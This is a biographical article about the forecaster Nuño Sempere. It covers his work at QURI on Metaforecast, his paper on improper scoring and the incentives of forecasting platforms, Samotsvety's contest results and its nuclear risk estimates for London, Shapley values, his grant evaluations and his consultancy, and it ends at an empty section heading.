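# Nuño Sempere: forecaster, researcher and founder of Sentinel

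## Education, entry into forecasting and research at QURI

Nuño Sempere is a Spanish forecaster, researcher and programmer. He leads Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, and does most of his forecasting with a group called Samotsvety. He came to both through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. By 2017 he was helping to run a summer camp on rationality. He worked on a forecasting experiment in 2019, held a research fellowship in Oxford in 2020, then spent a few years at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that researches forecasting and estimation. His work from 2021 includes the search engine Metaforecast and a paper on the incentives of forecasting websites. After QURI he set up a consultancy, Shapley Maximizers, and used its profits to start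 Sentinel.

### Early path

Sempere is the source for nearly all the available information about his life before 2019. His profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that he studied maths and philosophy, "dropped out in exasperation at the inefficiency" and picked up some development economics. He doesn't name a university or claim a degree. He may have learned some of the economics from two free MIT courses on global poverty, which he reviewed for the forum. He also wrote a blog on Spanish literature in what he calls a past life, and says it was popular.

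His other early work was a mix of contract programming, volunteering for EA organisations and his own research projects. He maintained a small package that ggplot2, a charting library for the statistics language R, relies on. He also helped organise the European Summer Program on Rationality, a camp for mathematically gifted teenagers, every year from 2017 to 2020 and again in 2022.

Sempere began paid research in 2020 with a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects. The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, then gave him a grant for "independent research on forecasting and optimal paths to improve the long-term".

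### How forecasters keep score

Sempere learned forecasting on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, websites where people give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The basic measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

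Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she scores 0.09 when it happens and 0.49 when it does not, and weighting those by her own 70% and 30% gives an expected score of 0.21. If she says 100%, she scores 0 when it happens and 1 when it does not, so she expects 0.30. No other answer does better than the honest one. With a belief of p and a stated probability of x, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², and the second term disappears only when x equals p. A rule with this property, under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule. (Some platforms add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.)

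Much of Sempere's early research examines what happens when a platform adds prizes, rankings or time limits to a good rule like this one.

### QURI and the amplification experiment

The programmer Ozzie Gooen founded QURI in 2019 to build software and do research for people working on important problems. The institute was always tiny. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) lists Sempere first among its full-time staff, "for a few years on research". By June 2022 QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sempere spent some of his time there evaluating other people's projects, and he wrote a forecasting newsletter alongside this work.

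The first published work that connects the two men dates from December 2019, before the job. A team that included both reported on an attempt to make better use of one good researcher's time. The first part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) defines generalist research as judging and combining claims across many fields without specialist knowledge of them. Few people do this well, so the team had forecasters predict what such a person would conclude, then checked only a random sample of the predictions. Since nobody knows in advance which questions the researcher will examine, forecasters have a reason to try on all of them, and ten evaluations could in principle be enough for a hundred questions.

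The second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes an experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and spent three minutes on each to record a first guess. Nineteen forecasters from EA circles and forecasting platforms then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research. Their pay depended on how far they beat the group's average. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours judging them. While doing so, she could read the sources and models that the forecasters had posted, but not their probabilities. She saw the probabilities only after reaching her verdicts, and she left the verdicts unchanged.

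The average of the nineteen forecasters' predictions scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale on which 0 is perfect, about the score for assigning a 70% probability to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses and the predictions of a comparison group of online crowdworkers both scored around −4, roughly the score for assigning 5% to an event that happens.

The gap looks huge, but the team gave several reasons to discount it. The experiment covered only eight claims. The organisers added the crowdworkers after the first run and did not tell them whose judgment they were predicting, and the crowdworkers put in less effort. The two groups' 95% confidence bands overlapped for roughly 80–90% of the experiment's length. Van Nostrand had also read the forecasters' evidence before judging, so the predictions may have partly shaped the verdicts they matched. A combined forecast cost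 about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, without counting the organisers' time. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a version with fewer predictions might have been worth the money. The experiment gave the team a tentative version of the existence proof it had wanted.

It is hard to tell how much of this work was Sempere's, because the team wrote its report as "we" throughout and did not divide the credit. He certainly worked on the analysis, since he separately published a set of plots of the experiment's data, but there is no evidence that he in particular designed the experiment.

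### Metaforecast

*Introducing Metaforecast* (Sempere and Gooen, 2021) names Sempere as the project's lead and Gooen as support. They launched Metaforecast on 7 March 2021, after a few weeks' work. Forecasting platforms had multiplied and asked similar questions in different words, so anyone who wanted to know the odds of an event had to search each site separately. Metaforecast was meant to fix this.

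The software fetched questions and current probabilities once a day, using each platform's data interface or, if it had none, reading its web pages. It converted them to a common format and let users search them by keyword. At launch it covered more than ten platforms and about 2,100 open questions, about 1,200 of them from Metaculus. It also held 17,000 public models from Guesstimate, a QURI tool for calculations with uncertain numbers.

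Sempere and Gooen gave the forecasts on Metaforecast, their search engine, one to five stars to show users how much to trust them. In Sempere's version, a Metaculus question earned two stars with fewer than 100 forecasts and four with more than 300; the dashboards of Good Judgment's professional forecasters earned four; and a Polymarket market earned three if it held over $1,000 and two if not. These ratings were the opinions of people who knew the platforms. Sempere and Gooen planned to replace them with measured accuracy as track records accumulated, and Metaforecast would then have evaluated the platforms as well as indexed them.

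Metaforecast's coverage grew quickly at first. A few months later, Sempere added the betting sites Kalshi and Betfair and two smaller sources, bringing the total to just over 3,500 questions (*Metaforecast update*, 2021). A Twitter bot and a Discord bot could query the database, and for a time so could Elicit, an AI research assistant that searched by meaning instead of matching words.

Metaforecast received outside funding in December 2021, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Sempere $10,000 for the site and its bot. The award was one of the small grants for which Alexander had invited readers to apply (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results*, 2021). Alexander said he had no expertise and relied on people in the field, who "described really appreciating Nuño's work". The grant paid for a developer, and the site gained price charts, a new interface for other programmers,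 and dashboards that collected questions on a theme. The developer then left for other forecasting work and progress slowed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022). By then, Sempere was doing most of the programming in his spare time.

In the grantee's report that Alexander printed in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Metaforecast was still online, but its dashboards "didn't take off", upkeep had been costly, and a rival service, adj.news, was perhaps the better choice. In June 2026, Gooen wrote that Metaforecast had not worked for some time and that QURI would formally wind it down.

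In October 2025, Sempere wrote in *NunoSempere's Quick takes* that people in and around EA who build forecasting software neglect distribution, and so will probably never get enough users to justify the effort. When asked for examples, he named two QURI products, and Gooen replied that this felt "highly targeted". Metaforecast fits the description too, though upkeep contributed at least as much to its failure. Any platform that changed its pages could break part of the index, and after the hired developer left, one person was largely responsible for repairs.

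### Incentives on forecasting platforms

Sempere's most technical work from his QURI years was *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, a June 2021 paper written with Alex Lawsen, who was then at King's Maths School in Britain. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argue that the leading platforms reward forecasters for things other than reporting their true beliefs. The title borrows the term "alignment" from AI safety, where it means getting a system to pursue what its makers actually want. They describe two kinds of failure, one in which forecasters report honestly but the score measures the wrong thing, and another in which forecasters can gain by lying.

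An honest forecaster whose Brier score averages 0.21 will, on average, worsen it by answering a question whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%, even if she knows that probability exactly. A 50% forecast on a fair coin flip, for example, scores 0.25. Ranking people by average score therefore encourages them to skip the hard questions. Ranking them by accumulated points has the opposite fault of encouraging them to answer everything, if necessary by copying the crowd. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by entering the community's median without any thought.

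When forecasters are scored on relative accuracy, they also lose by sharing information. Eight of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, though one commented on 60%. Sempere and Lawsen call the link between incentives and low commenting a hypothesis. But another of the ten told them about commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because "it's better for me not to share".

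Prizes for the top places can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose eleven people forecast a single event that they all believe is 70% likely, with one prize for the best score and ties broken at random. If everyone says 70%, each has a one-in-eleven chance of winning, about 9%. If one of them says 100% instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but her chance of winning rises nearly eightfold. Her advantage comes from differing from the others, so if the other ten all said 100%, she would do best to say something lower and win alone in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen.

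The effect weakens as the number of questions grows, so Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments to see how much of it remains. They put one perfect forecaster, who knew the true distribution behind every question, into a five-question contest with 30 weaker players. Answering honestly, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one answer raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With 5,000 runs for each setting, the difference between distorting one answer and two could be chance, and picking the best of many settings somewhat inflates the result. A player drawn at random would reach the top three about 10% of the time, so perfect knowledge helps very little over five questions. In a second simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled players who pushed their most uncertain answer to 0% or 100% reached the top five more often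 than equally skilled players who answered honestly.

The paper's strongest finding, which holds even without prizes, is that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell used a scoring rule that was not proper: forecasters could improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Both platforms multiplied the Brier score by the share of a question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a forecast in place. When a question closed early, they counted its lifetime only up to that point. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of resolving "yes" within two weeks, and otherwise run for a year and resolve "no". The first two weeks make up the whole score if the question resolves "yes", but only 2/52 of it if the question resolves "no", and the forecaster can say 0% for the remaining fifty weeks. Starting with too high a forecast therefore barely worsens the score when the answer is "no".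 A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by forecasting 74% for those first two weeks.

Sempere and Lawsen also consider an extreme case, a 1% chance that a two-year question resolves on its first day, and calculate the best answer as 99.86%. They mistakenly entered 1% into the formula as 1 instead of 0.01, and the corrected answer is about 88%. Their argument still holds, because the distortion does approach 100% as the early window shrinks.

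As evidence that the flaw mattered in practice, the paper cites a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast began suspiciously high. One question proves little, but Good Judgment's reply is stronger support. The company said it already knew of the flaw and had raised it with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the tournament that made "superforecasters" famous. Other participants in that programme had voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform, which its professional forecasters use, has a proper scoring rule.

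The same flaw can reward "extremizing", or pushing a crowd's average towards 0% or 100%, which was part of the winning method in that tournament. But Sempere and Lawsen estimated that the effect was small, and noted that the superforecasters' lead over rival teams was far larger than the flaw could explain.

Their remedies follow the faults one by one:

- **Top-heavy prizes.** Hold a lottery in which a better score earns more tickets, or spread the prize over many more questions. In the eleven-person example, with tickets in proportion to one minus the Brier score, saying 100% yields about a 7% chance and honesty 9%, so the temptation is gone.
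- **Reputation.** Keep the winners anonymous, because fame can tempt people as much as cash.
- **Choice of questions.** Make everyone answer everything, or enter the community's median for anyone who has not answered.
- **Early closing.** Measure participation against the question's full planned lifetime. This makes the rule proper, at the price of puzzling users, who get less credit for questions that end early.
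- **Secrecy.** Score people as a group, separate those who gather information from those who make predictions, or pay each forecaster partly for the accuracy of the crowd.

Paying for the crowd's accuracy is the most ambitious of these, but it works only if the score itself is the payment, so the organiser cannot fix the total prize money in advance. Sempere and Lawsen concede that few funders would accept this.

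People who design forecasting tests still use the paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), on how to measure the forecasting ability of AI systems, cites it. The earlier paper's example of a forecaster chasing points is a comment by Misha Yagudin, who expected to have stopped caring about the score by the time the question could resolve "no". A footnote says that one of the paper's authors forecast in a team with Yagudin and did not quite share this attitude. Yagudin, Sempere and Eli Lifland were the main founders of Samotsvety.

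### FTX and the departure from QURI

While still doing research of this kind, Sempere spent some time in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, on a fellowship the company offered to people in effective altruism. He also did "a bunch of work" for the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm. The foundation ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Sempere writes that the work "then went to waste". He does not describe the work or date the fellowship.

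It is also unclear exactly when Sempere left QURI. He says the consultancy came after QURI and before Sentinel, but gives no years. Gooen says only that the full-time staff was first Sempere, then Slava Matyuhin, who worked on the estimation language Squiggle, and for the last year mainly Gooen alone. In June 2026 Gooen left for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI now has no full-time employees and does no new research.

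## Samotsvety and Sempere's forecasting record

Samotsvety, named after a Soviet rock band, grew out of the team that Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland formed on CSET-Foretell, a platform that covered technology and security. The platform began at Georgetown University, and RAND later ran it as INFER. Yagudin now runs a research organisation, Arb Research, and Lifland is an AI researcher.

In 2020 the three picked two Foretell questions a week, researched them separately and compared answers for about an hour on Sundays. They rarely reached the same number. The group grew by adding other people with good scores. Two of the outside forecasters who helped with its first nuclear estimate, in March 2022, later appeared on its member list, as did Molly Hickman, another Foretell leader. The list now has sixteen people, half of whom hold the title of superforecaster, which the company Good Judgment gives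 to its most accurate forecasters.

The journalist Dylan Matthews sat in on a Saturday meeting of Samotsvety for a 2024 profile in Vox, which (Roughly) Daily's *Prediction is very difficult, especially if it’s about the future* quotes at length. Sempere, then 25, led the session and asked for the odds that China would control at least half of Taiwan's territory by 2030. He and one other member said 8%, and the highest answer was 24%.

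### Methods

The best description of how Sempere forecasts is *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020), from November 2020, when he topped Foretell's leaderboard of more than 500 people. Pineda interviewed several of the leaders and found that they all started from a base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before, then adjusted for the details of the case. They also all revised their forecasts often, in small steps.

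Sempere told Pineda that when there was too little history for a base rate, he started with either an ignorance prior, which spreads the probability evenly over the possible answers, or a Laplace prior, for events that have not happened yet. Pineda gives the Laplace prior as 1/(n + 1) after n uneventful periods, so four uneventful weeks imply a 20% chance of the event in the fifth. The standard formula is 1/(n + 2), which gives 17%, and Sempere used that version in his 2022 model of nuclear war. He then looked for anything that set the case apart, such as a country's politics. He updated his forecasts about once a week, often by less than 5% and occasionally by more than 10%.

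Among the others, a political scientist rechecked every forecast weekly instead of waiting for news, and a doctoral student in China adjusted towards other people's views. Pineda cites research supporting the two shared habits, but the interviews alone can't show that the habits produced the scores, because they covered only top scorers.

Samotsvety combines its members' forecasts by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. In October 2022, for example, seven members put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%. The middle five forecasts are converted to odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of these odds, which converts back to a probability of 5.3%. A plain average of all seven forecasts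 would have been 8.2%.

Dropping the extremes matters a lot for rare events, because one tiny number can pull a geometric mean far down. Dropping them raised the March 2022 estimate about eightfold.

### Contest results

Samotsvety reports that its team won both of the first two Foretell seasons. In 2020 its relative score (lower is better) was −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it was −3.259, against −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the platform's "Pro Forecasters".

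A relative score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the same questions. The platform subtracts the crowd's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question, then adds up the differences. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. A Brier score cannot exceed 2, even on the scale that counts "yes" and "no" separately, so −3.259 must be a total over several questions.

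Scott Alexander made the 2021 result famous when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) that Samotsvety had won "by an absolutely obscene margin". He also quoted a claim that it was around twice as good as the next team on relative Brier score. That claim seems to come from Samotsvety itself, since an earlier version of its track record gives the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039 and calls the team "a bit more than twice as good".

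Dividing one relative score by another doesn't measure how much more accurate a team is. Suppose that over ten questions the crowd's average error is 0.30, team A's is 0.20 and team B's is 0.25. Their relative scores are −1.0 and −0.5, a ratio of two, yet A's error is only a fifth smaller than B's. If B had answered twenty questions equally well, its relative score would also have been −1.0. Dividing the 2020 scores this way would make Samotsvety fifteen times as good as the runner-up. Against the Pro Forecasters, whose 2021 score on the earlier page was +0.064, the ratio is negative and therefore meaningless.

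Samotsvety's wins are not in much doubt. According to the Vox profile quoted in the group's *Media mentions*, the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history were all members, and the gap between them and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth. The profile also quotes Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, who admired the group's accuracy and "their commitment to scoring their own accuracy". However, Sempere and Lawsen had shown that two platforms, including Foretell, used improper scoring rules, so Foretell's scores were an imperfect measure of everyone's accuracy.

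Sempere's own results were among the best in the group. He finished in the top five in Foretell's first season, came second in 2021, and ranked second on the all-time list in early 2024. Samotsvety's page gives conflicting results for the 2020 season, listing the three founders in fifth, sixth and seventh place but also listing Lifland in first.

On Good Judgment Open, Sempere's Brier score is 0.206, against a median of 0.29. The site's scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. If all his questions had been yes-or-no, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect to score 0.206 by being 88% sure every time, and 0.29 by being 82% sure. Because zero means no error, the scores can be compared as a ratio, and Sempere's is 29% lower than the median. Of the twelve members who list their score as a ratio to the median, three do better.

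### Ukraine and Kabul

Samotsvety anticipated Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made about $19,000 on prediction markets from that forecast. As of September 2022, it ranked fourth on the leaderboard of Insight Prediction, then a new market, and one large bet was enough to put it there.

Good Judgment's superforecasters had more trouble with the invasion. According to one Samotsvety member's later summary of their postmortem, they had relied too much on certain base rates and underestimated Putin's willingness to take major risks. Sempere also starts from base rates, so the method did not guarantee the right answer. A bet on a single event, however large, also provides only one data point about forecasting skill.

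The speed of the Taliban's advance before the fall of Kabul in August 2021 surprised many forecasters, and Sempere published a postmortem on it. The group's list of achievements includes the Ukraine bet but not Kabul. Anyone judging its record on world events would want questions chosen before the answers were known, and neither case is a substitute for that. Hickman writes in *How Not To Predict The Future* that even the best forecasters make mistakes, and that one of the two main kinds is trusting one's preconceptions too much.

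### The nuclear risk estimates

Two weeks into the war, some people in effective altruism were wondering whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters to estimate the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. The group chose London because it seemed a likely target and because many effective altruists live there.

The calculation multiplies four numbers:

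- a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within the month;
- an 18% chance that London is hit if so;
- a 25% chance that a well-informed person fails to get out first;
- a 78% chance of death for someone still there.

The product is about a 24 in a million chance of death, or 24 micromorts. For someone with fifty years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life, less than most people would lose by moving out. The group advised against evacuating.

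Sempere's own model for the first step was very simple. He took 1953 as the first year of Russian nuclear weapons, applied the Laplace rule to the years since, and converted the result to a monthly risk. He then halved it to 0.059% because he thought the rule "tends to overestimate stuff". He personally believed the chance of London being hit after an exchange was 5%, well below the group's 18%.

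Readers objected that the risk of nuclear war in a month like this could not be close to the average. One argued that the risk is low in most months and very high in a few, so the right comparison was with past crises. Yagudin replied that this argument could raise the estimate only by a limited amount. If a month is 100 times as dangerous as the average, such months must make up less than 1% of the total, or the average would be higher. He thought a reasonable forecaster would have given a serious worsening in Ukraine more than a 10% chance, which limits the increase to about tenfold.

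Lifland at first gave a 25% chance that the estimate was ten times too low and a 5% chance that it was a hundred times too low. Another reader pointed out that these probabilities implied an expected risk almost eight times the published figure, mostly because of the small chance of a hundredfold error. Lifland then cut them to 10% and 0.5%, which still implied roughly doubling the estimate.

The most detailed criticism came from J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked in the US Senate on approval of the New START arms treaty. Josh Rosenberg, who works with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, edited it. Scoblic and Rosenberg went through the same chain but began with conventional war, which Scoblic thought would almost certainly come first. He estimated a 5% chance of conventional war within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn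 nuclear.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic and Rosenberg |
|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Informed person fails to escape | 25% | 70% |
| Death if still in London | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death within a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Most of the fifteenfold gap comes from the two middle rows. Whether anyone can stop a nuclear war from escalating is one of the oldest disputes in strategy, and Scoblic thought the group took a confident side without good reasons when it chose 18%. London contains the kind of command and political targets that Russian doctrine names. He also rejected the group's claim that "new de-escalation methods" had made the world safer since the Cold War, because its example was a hotline set up in 1963 and most of the arms control treaties had since collapsed.

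Some experts doubted that anyone should produce a number at all. Scoblic and Rosenberg quote James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than fifteen years and supports probabilistic forecasting, as saying that he couldn't estimate even the order of magnitude. Scoblic also objected to measuring nuclear war in lost hours, writing that it made war sound like the time lost to a short daily nap and would put policymakers off. A reader replied that the post was for people deciding whether to leave town, who needed the figure in hours.

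Yagudin and Sempere replied that two corrections would close the gap. They said their readers were unusually ready to leave early, which accounted for a factor of about three. Scoblic had also started from a 0.38% yearly risk of a US–Russian exchange, the plain average of a survey of estimates. The geometric mean of the odds gave 0.13%, and they thought this accounted for another factor of 1.5 to 3.

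Scoblic largely accepted the first point, provided that people really would leave at early warning signs, and agreed that the second would lower his estimate a bit. But together the two points account for at most a ninefold difference, and the second barely affects his calculation, which went through conventional war and did not use the survey figure. They still disagreed about escalation. Yagudin and Sempere argued that someone with no information about which of four outcomes would happen, from a one-off accident to an attack on a city like London, should give each 25%, and that both sides' wish to survive should lower the probability of the last. Scoblic replied that the answer depended on how one drew up the list, since splitting "containment" into several outcomes could make escalation look as unlikely as one liked. He is right, and ignorance priors in general have this weakness.

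Others also misreported the estimate. CNN reported the group's 0.8% yearly chance of any NATO–Russia exchange as the chance of an attack on London, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gave the 24 micromorts as a weekly risk. That autumn, Samotsvety itself mistakenly listed Scoblic's 5% chance of conventional war within a year as his monthly chance of a nuclear exchange, which inflated his implied risk to London almost fiftyfold.

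In an update of 3 October 2022, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year at 16%. Individual forecasts ranged from 0.5% to 42%. The group put the chance of a nuclear attack on London at 0.02%, allowing up to a month between each step of escalation. It corrected an error in its aggregation the next day, and within about two weeks it described the estimates as somewhat out of date.

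When the members estimated the London risk for October directly, they got 0.066%, three times the figure they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The direct estimate should have been lower, because the direct question left less time for escalation. Sempere called a threefold difference fairly normal for events this unlikely and trusted the multiplied figure more.

He was harder on himself about the change since March. He thought it suggested that he had failed to allow for how the war might develop in his earlier forecast, and that the group should perhaps move its forecasts closer to 50%. Other members disagreed because the March forecast had covered only one month. Sempere also regretted not deferring more to a former senior US official who had earlier given him a 20% probability of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year.

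### Contest scores and rare events

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the year after the October forecast. That outcome best fits the forecast of the member who said 0.5%, but even the member who said 42% thought it more likely than not. The London forecasts are much harder to test. The March figures imply a monthly chance of an attack of about 0.012% for Samotsvety and 0.068% for Scoblic. If both risks stayed constant, London would have to go about 165 years without a nuclear attack before the evidence favoured the lower figure by three to one. The blogger Zvi, who attempted the calculation himself in *Ukraine Post #8*, likewise calls scoring rules and wagers "essentially useless here".

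Contest results show that Samotsvety's members are good at judging evidence on questions that resolve within months, which is some reason to prefer their guesses to a random person's. The results don't show whether the members can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, or whether they know more about escalation than people who study it. The case for preferring generalists to experts is also weaker than commonly believed. In *Forecasting Newsletter*, Sempere (2022) wrote that the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% was unjustified, because most past studies had not compared like with like.

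Samotsvety now offers forecasting as a consultancy, and some members also work for Sentinel. The group faces new competition from AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, the kind Samotsvety became known for, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. It is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, like the later steps of the nuclear estimate.

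## Evaluations, consulting, newsletter and blog

In much of his work outside forecasting, Sempere tries to quantify how much good a project does. He began with the question of how to divide credit for a result among the people who produced it.

### Shapley values

People in effective altruism usually measure a person's contribution by its counterfactual impact, the difference between the world with the contribution and the world without it. Suppose a project worth 100 fails unless both Alice and Bob fund it. Each can then claim the full 100, so together they claim 200.

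The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the 100 between them by averaging how much each participant adds to the total across every order in which they could join. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100. Alice and Bob each join second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 50.

In *Shapley values* (2019), Sempere argued that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. For example, two donors with $1,000 each could either fund one project together, worth 15, or fund separate projects worth 10 each. By counterfactual reasoning, each donor can claim all 15 for the joint project, so both choose it, even though the separate projects would produce a total of 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with only 7.5 for the joint project, so they choose the separate ones. Counterfactual reasoning can also give too little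 credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

The main objection is that other people's decisions are often already settled. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can add 15 by completing it or 10 by funding something else. A simple use of Shapley values credits her with only 7.5 for completing it, which would lead her to make the worse choice. Defenders of the measure replied on the EA Forum that the calculation should take a settled payment as given. Alice is then the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value. They added that large funders rarely face settled decisions, because other funders watch them and adjust.

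That reply does not support Sempere's more ambitious claim that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. He gave an informal proof, but the claim fails in some cases. Suppose two donors have $5,000 each. One charity can save three lives with $5,000 but has no use for more, and another can save one life with the same sum. If both donors give to the first charity, they split the credit for three lives and get 1.5 each. A donor who switched to the second charity would save a fourth life but get credit for only that one, so neither switches. Shapley values are therefore better for dividing credit afterwards than for deciding where to give.

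The result also depends on who counts as a participant. In Sempere's hypothetical example, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its ten million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. Sempere also admitted that the measure is hard to compute for large groups, since the number of possible coalitions doubles with each new participant. He built an online calculator for small cases.

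### Evaluating grants and organisations

In June 2021, Sempere published two sets of evaluations eight days apart. The first, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covered grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The fund had also supported his own research. He searched Google, the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong for each grantee and judged whether the project had met expectations. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

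| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He called this a 30 to 40% success rate and found it intuitively disappointing, though perhaps right for a fund that takes risks. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations, and the 40% matches their share of the money.

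Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private, partly because a mistaken one could harm the person judged. He did publish one on Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had received $39,000. Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at about seven cents a view. He then used Shapley reasoning to split the credit with viewers who also paid Miles, and thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He did not know whether the views had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

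A quick search can miss the work of people who publish little online. Sempere first took a lack of public information as a sign of failure, then followed up on some of the grants and found that the work existed but was unpublished or hard to find. By his own count, the evaluation had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones. An earlier evaluation, of ten prize-winning EA Forum posts, had significant errors on at least three of them.

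He gave those counts in the second set, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021), which reviews organisations that work on humanity's long-run future. He had hoped to estimate each one's impact in a common unit and rank them, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, but he ended up with lists of questions and tentative answers instead of a ranking.

The most quantitative review was of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe that blocks out the sun, such as a nuclear war. ALLFED's model gave about 95% confidence that extra money did more good there than in AI safety. Sempere replaced the inputs he disagreed with, and the figure fell to about 50%. With his inputs, the chance that the comparison would still favour ALLFED at $100 million of spending was 15%, compared with 60% in ALLFED's version, though he thought 15% was too low.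 The original confidence depended heavily on a few guesses, and the guesses Sempere replaced them with were not much more certain.

Other reviews relied on his personal judgment. He skimmed the past work of researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and classed about five as aligned with his priorities, four as uncertain and fourteen as "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this almost unfairly subjective. He found the Future of Humanity Institute too large to assess, so he went by its reputation. He had been a fellow there the summer before.

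Sempere also asked several researchers to compare the value of different works or grants, for example by estimating how many times as valuable one was as another. He lists one such experiment on the 2018 AI safety grants of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune. The researchers in these experiments disagreed widely, so an average of their answers would be a poor guide to a grant's value.

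### Shapley Maximizers

Sempere turned this kind of work into a business, Shapley Maximizers, which he ran with some help from collaborators. It offered evaluations of projects and organisations, estimates of the value of different options, research, programming, workshops and career advice. Clients could also hire his "most disagreeable self" to find faults in a proposal. He referred people who wanted specific forecasts to Samotsvety.

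Sempere charged $100 for an hour's conversation with someone early in their career, and charged richer clients $500 for about two hours, including preparation. Ten hours of work on a subject he already knew cost $2,000, and about 100 hours, enough to evaluate an organisation, cost $15,000. He negotiated the price of larger projects.

His ideal client was already doing something valuable, wanted to know how to do it better and could tolerate disagreement. He also described an "anti-client", who had already made a decision and wanted a rubber stamp, or who would commission a forecast that wouldn't inform any decision.

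Sempere advertised the consultancy with testimonials from three named clients. Pablo Stafforini had read the shallow evaluations and hired Sempere to assess the EA Wiki, which Stafforini edited at the time. Jaime Sevilla, an AI researcher, hired him to review an article on AI and forecasting. Gavin Leech wrote that Sempere had solved a badly specified problem "to everyone's satisfaction", but didn't say what the problem was. Sempere chose which testimonials to publish, so they show that some clients were pleased but not how often his advice was right.

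He says the consultancy was very profitable but gives no figures. He is winding it down, though he still accepts estimation work for big decisions.

### The newsletter, the blog and the EA Forum

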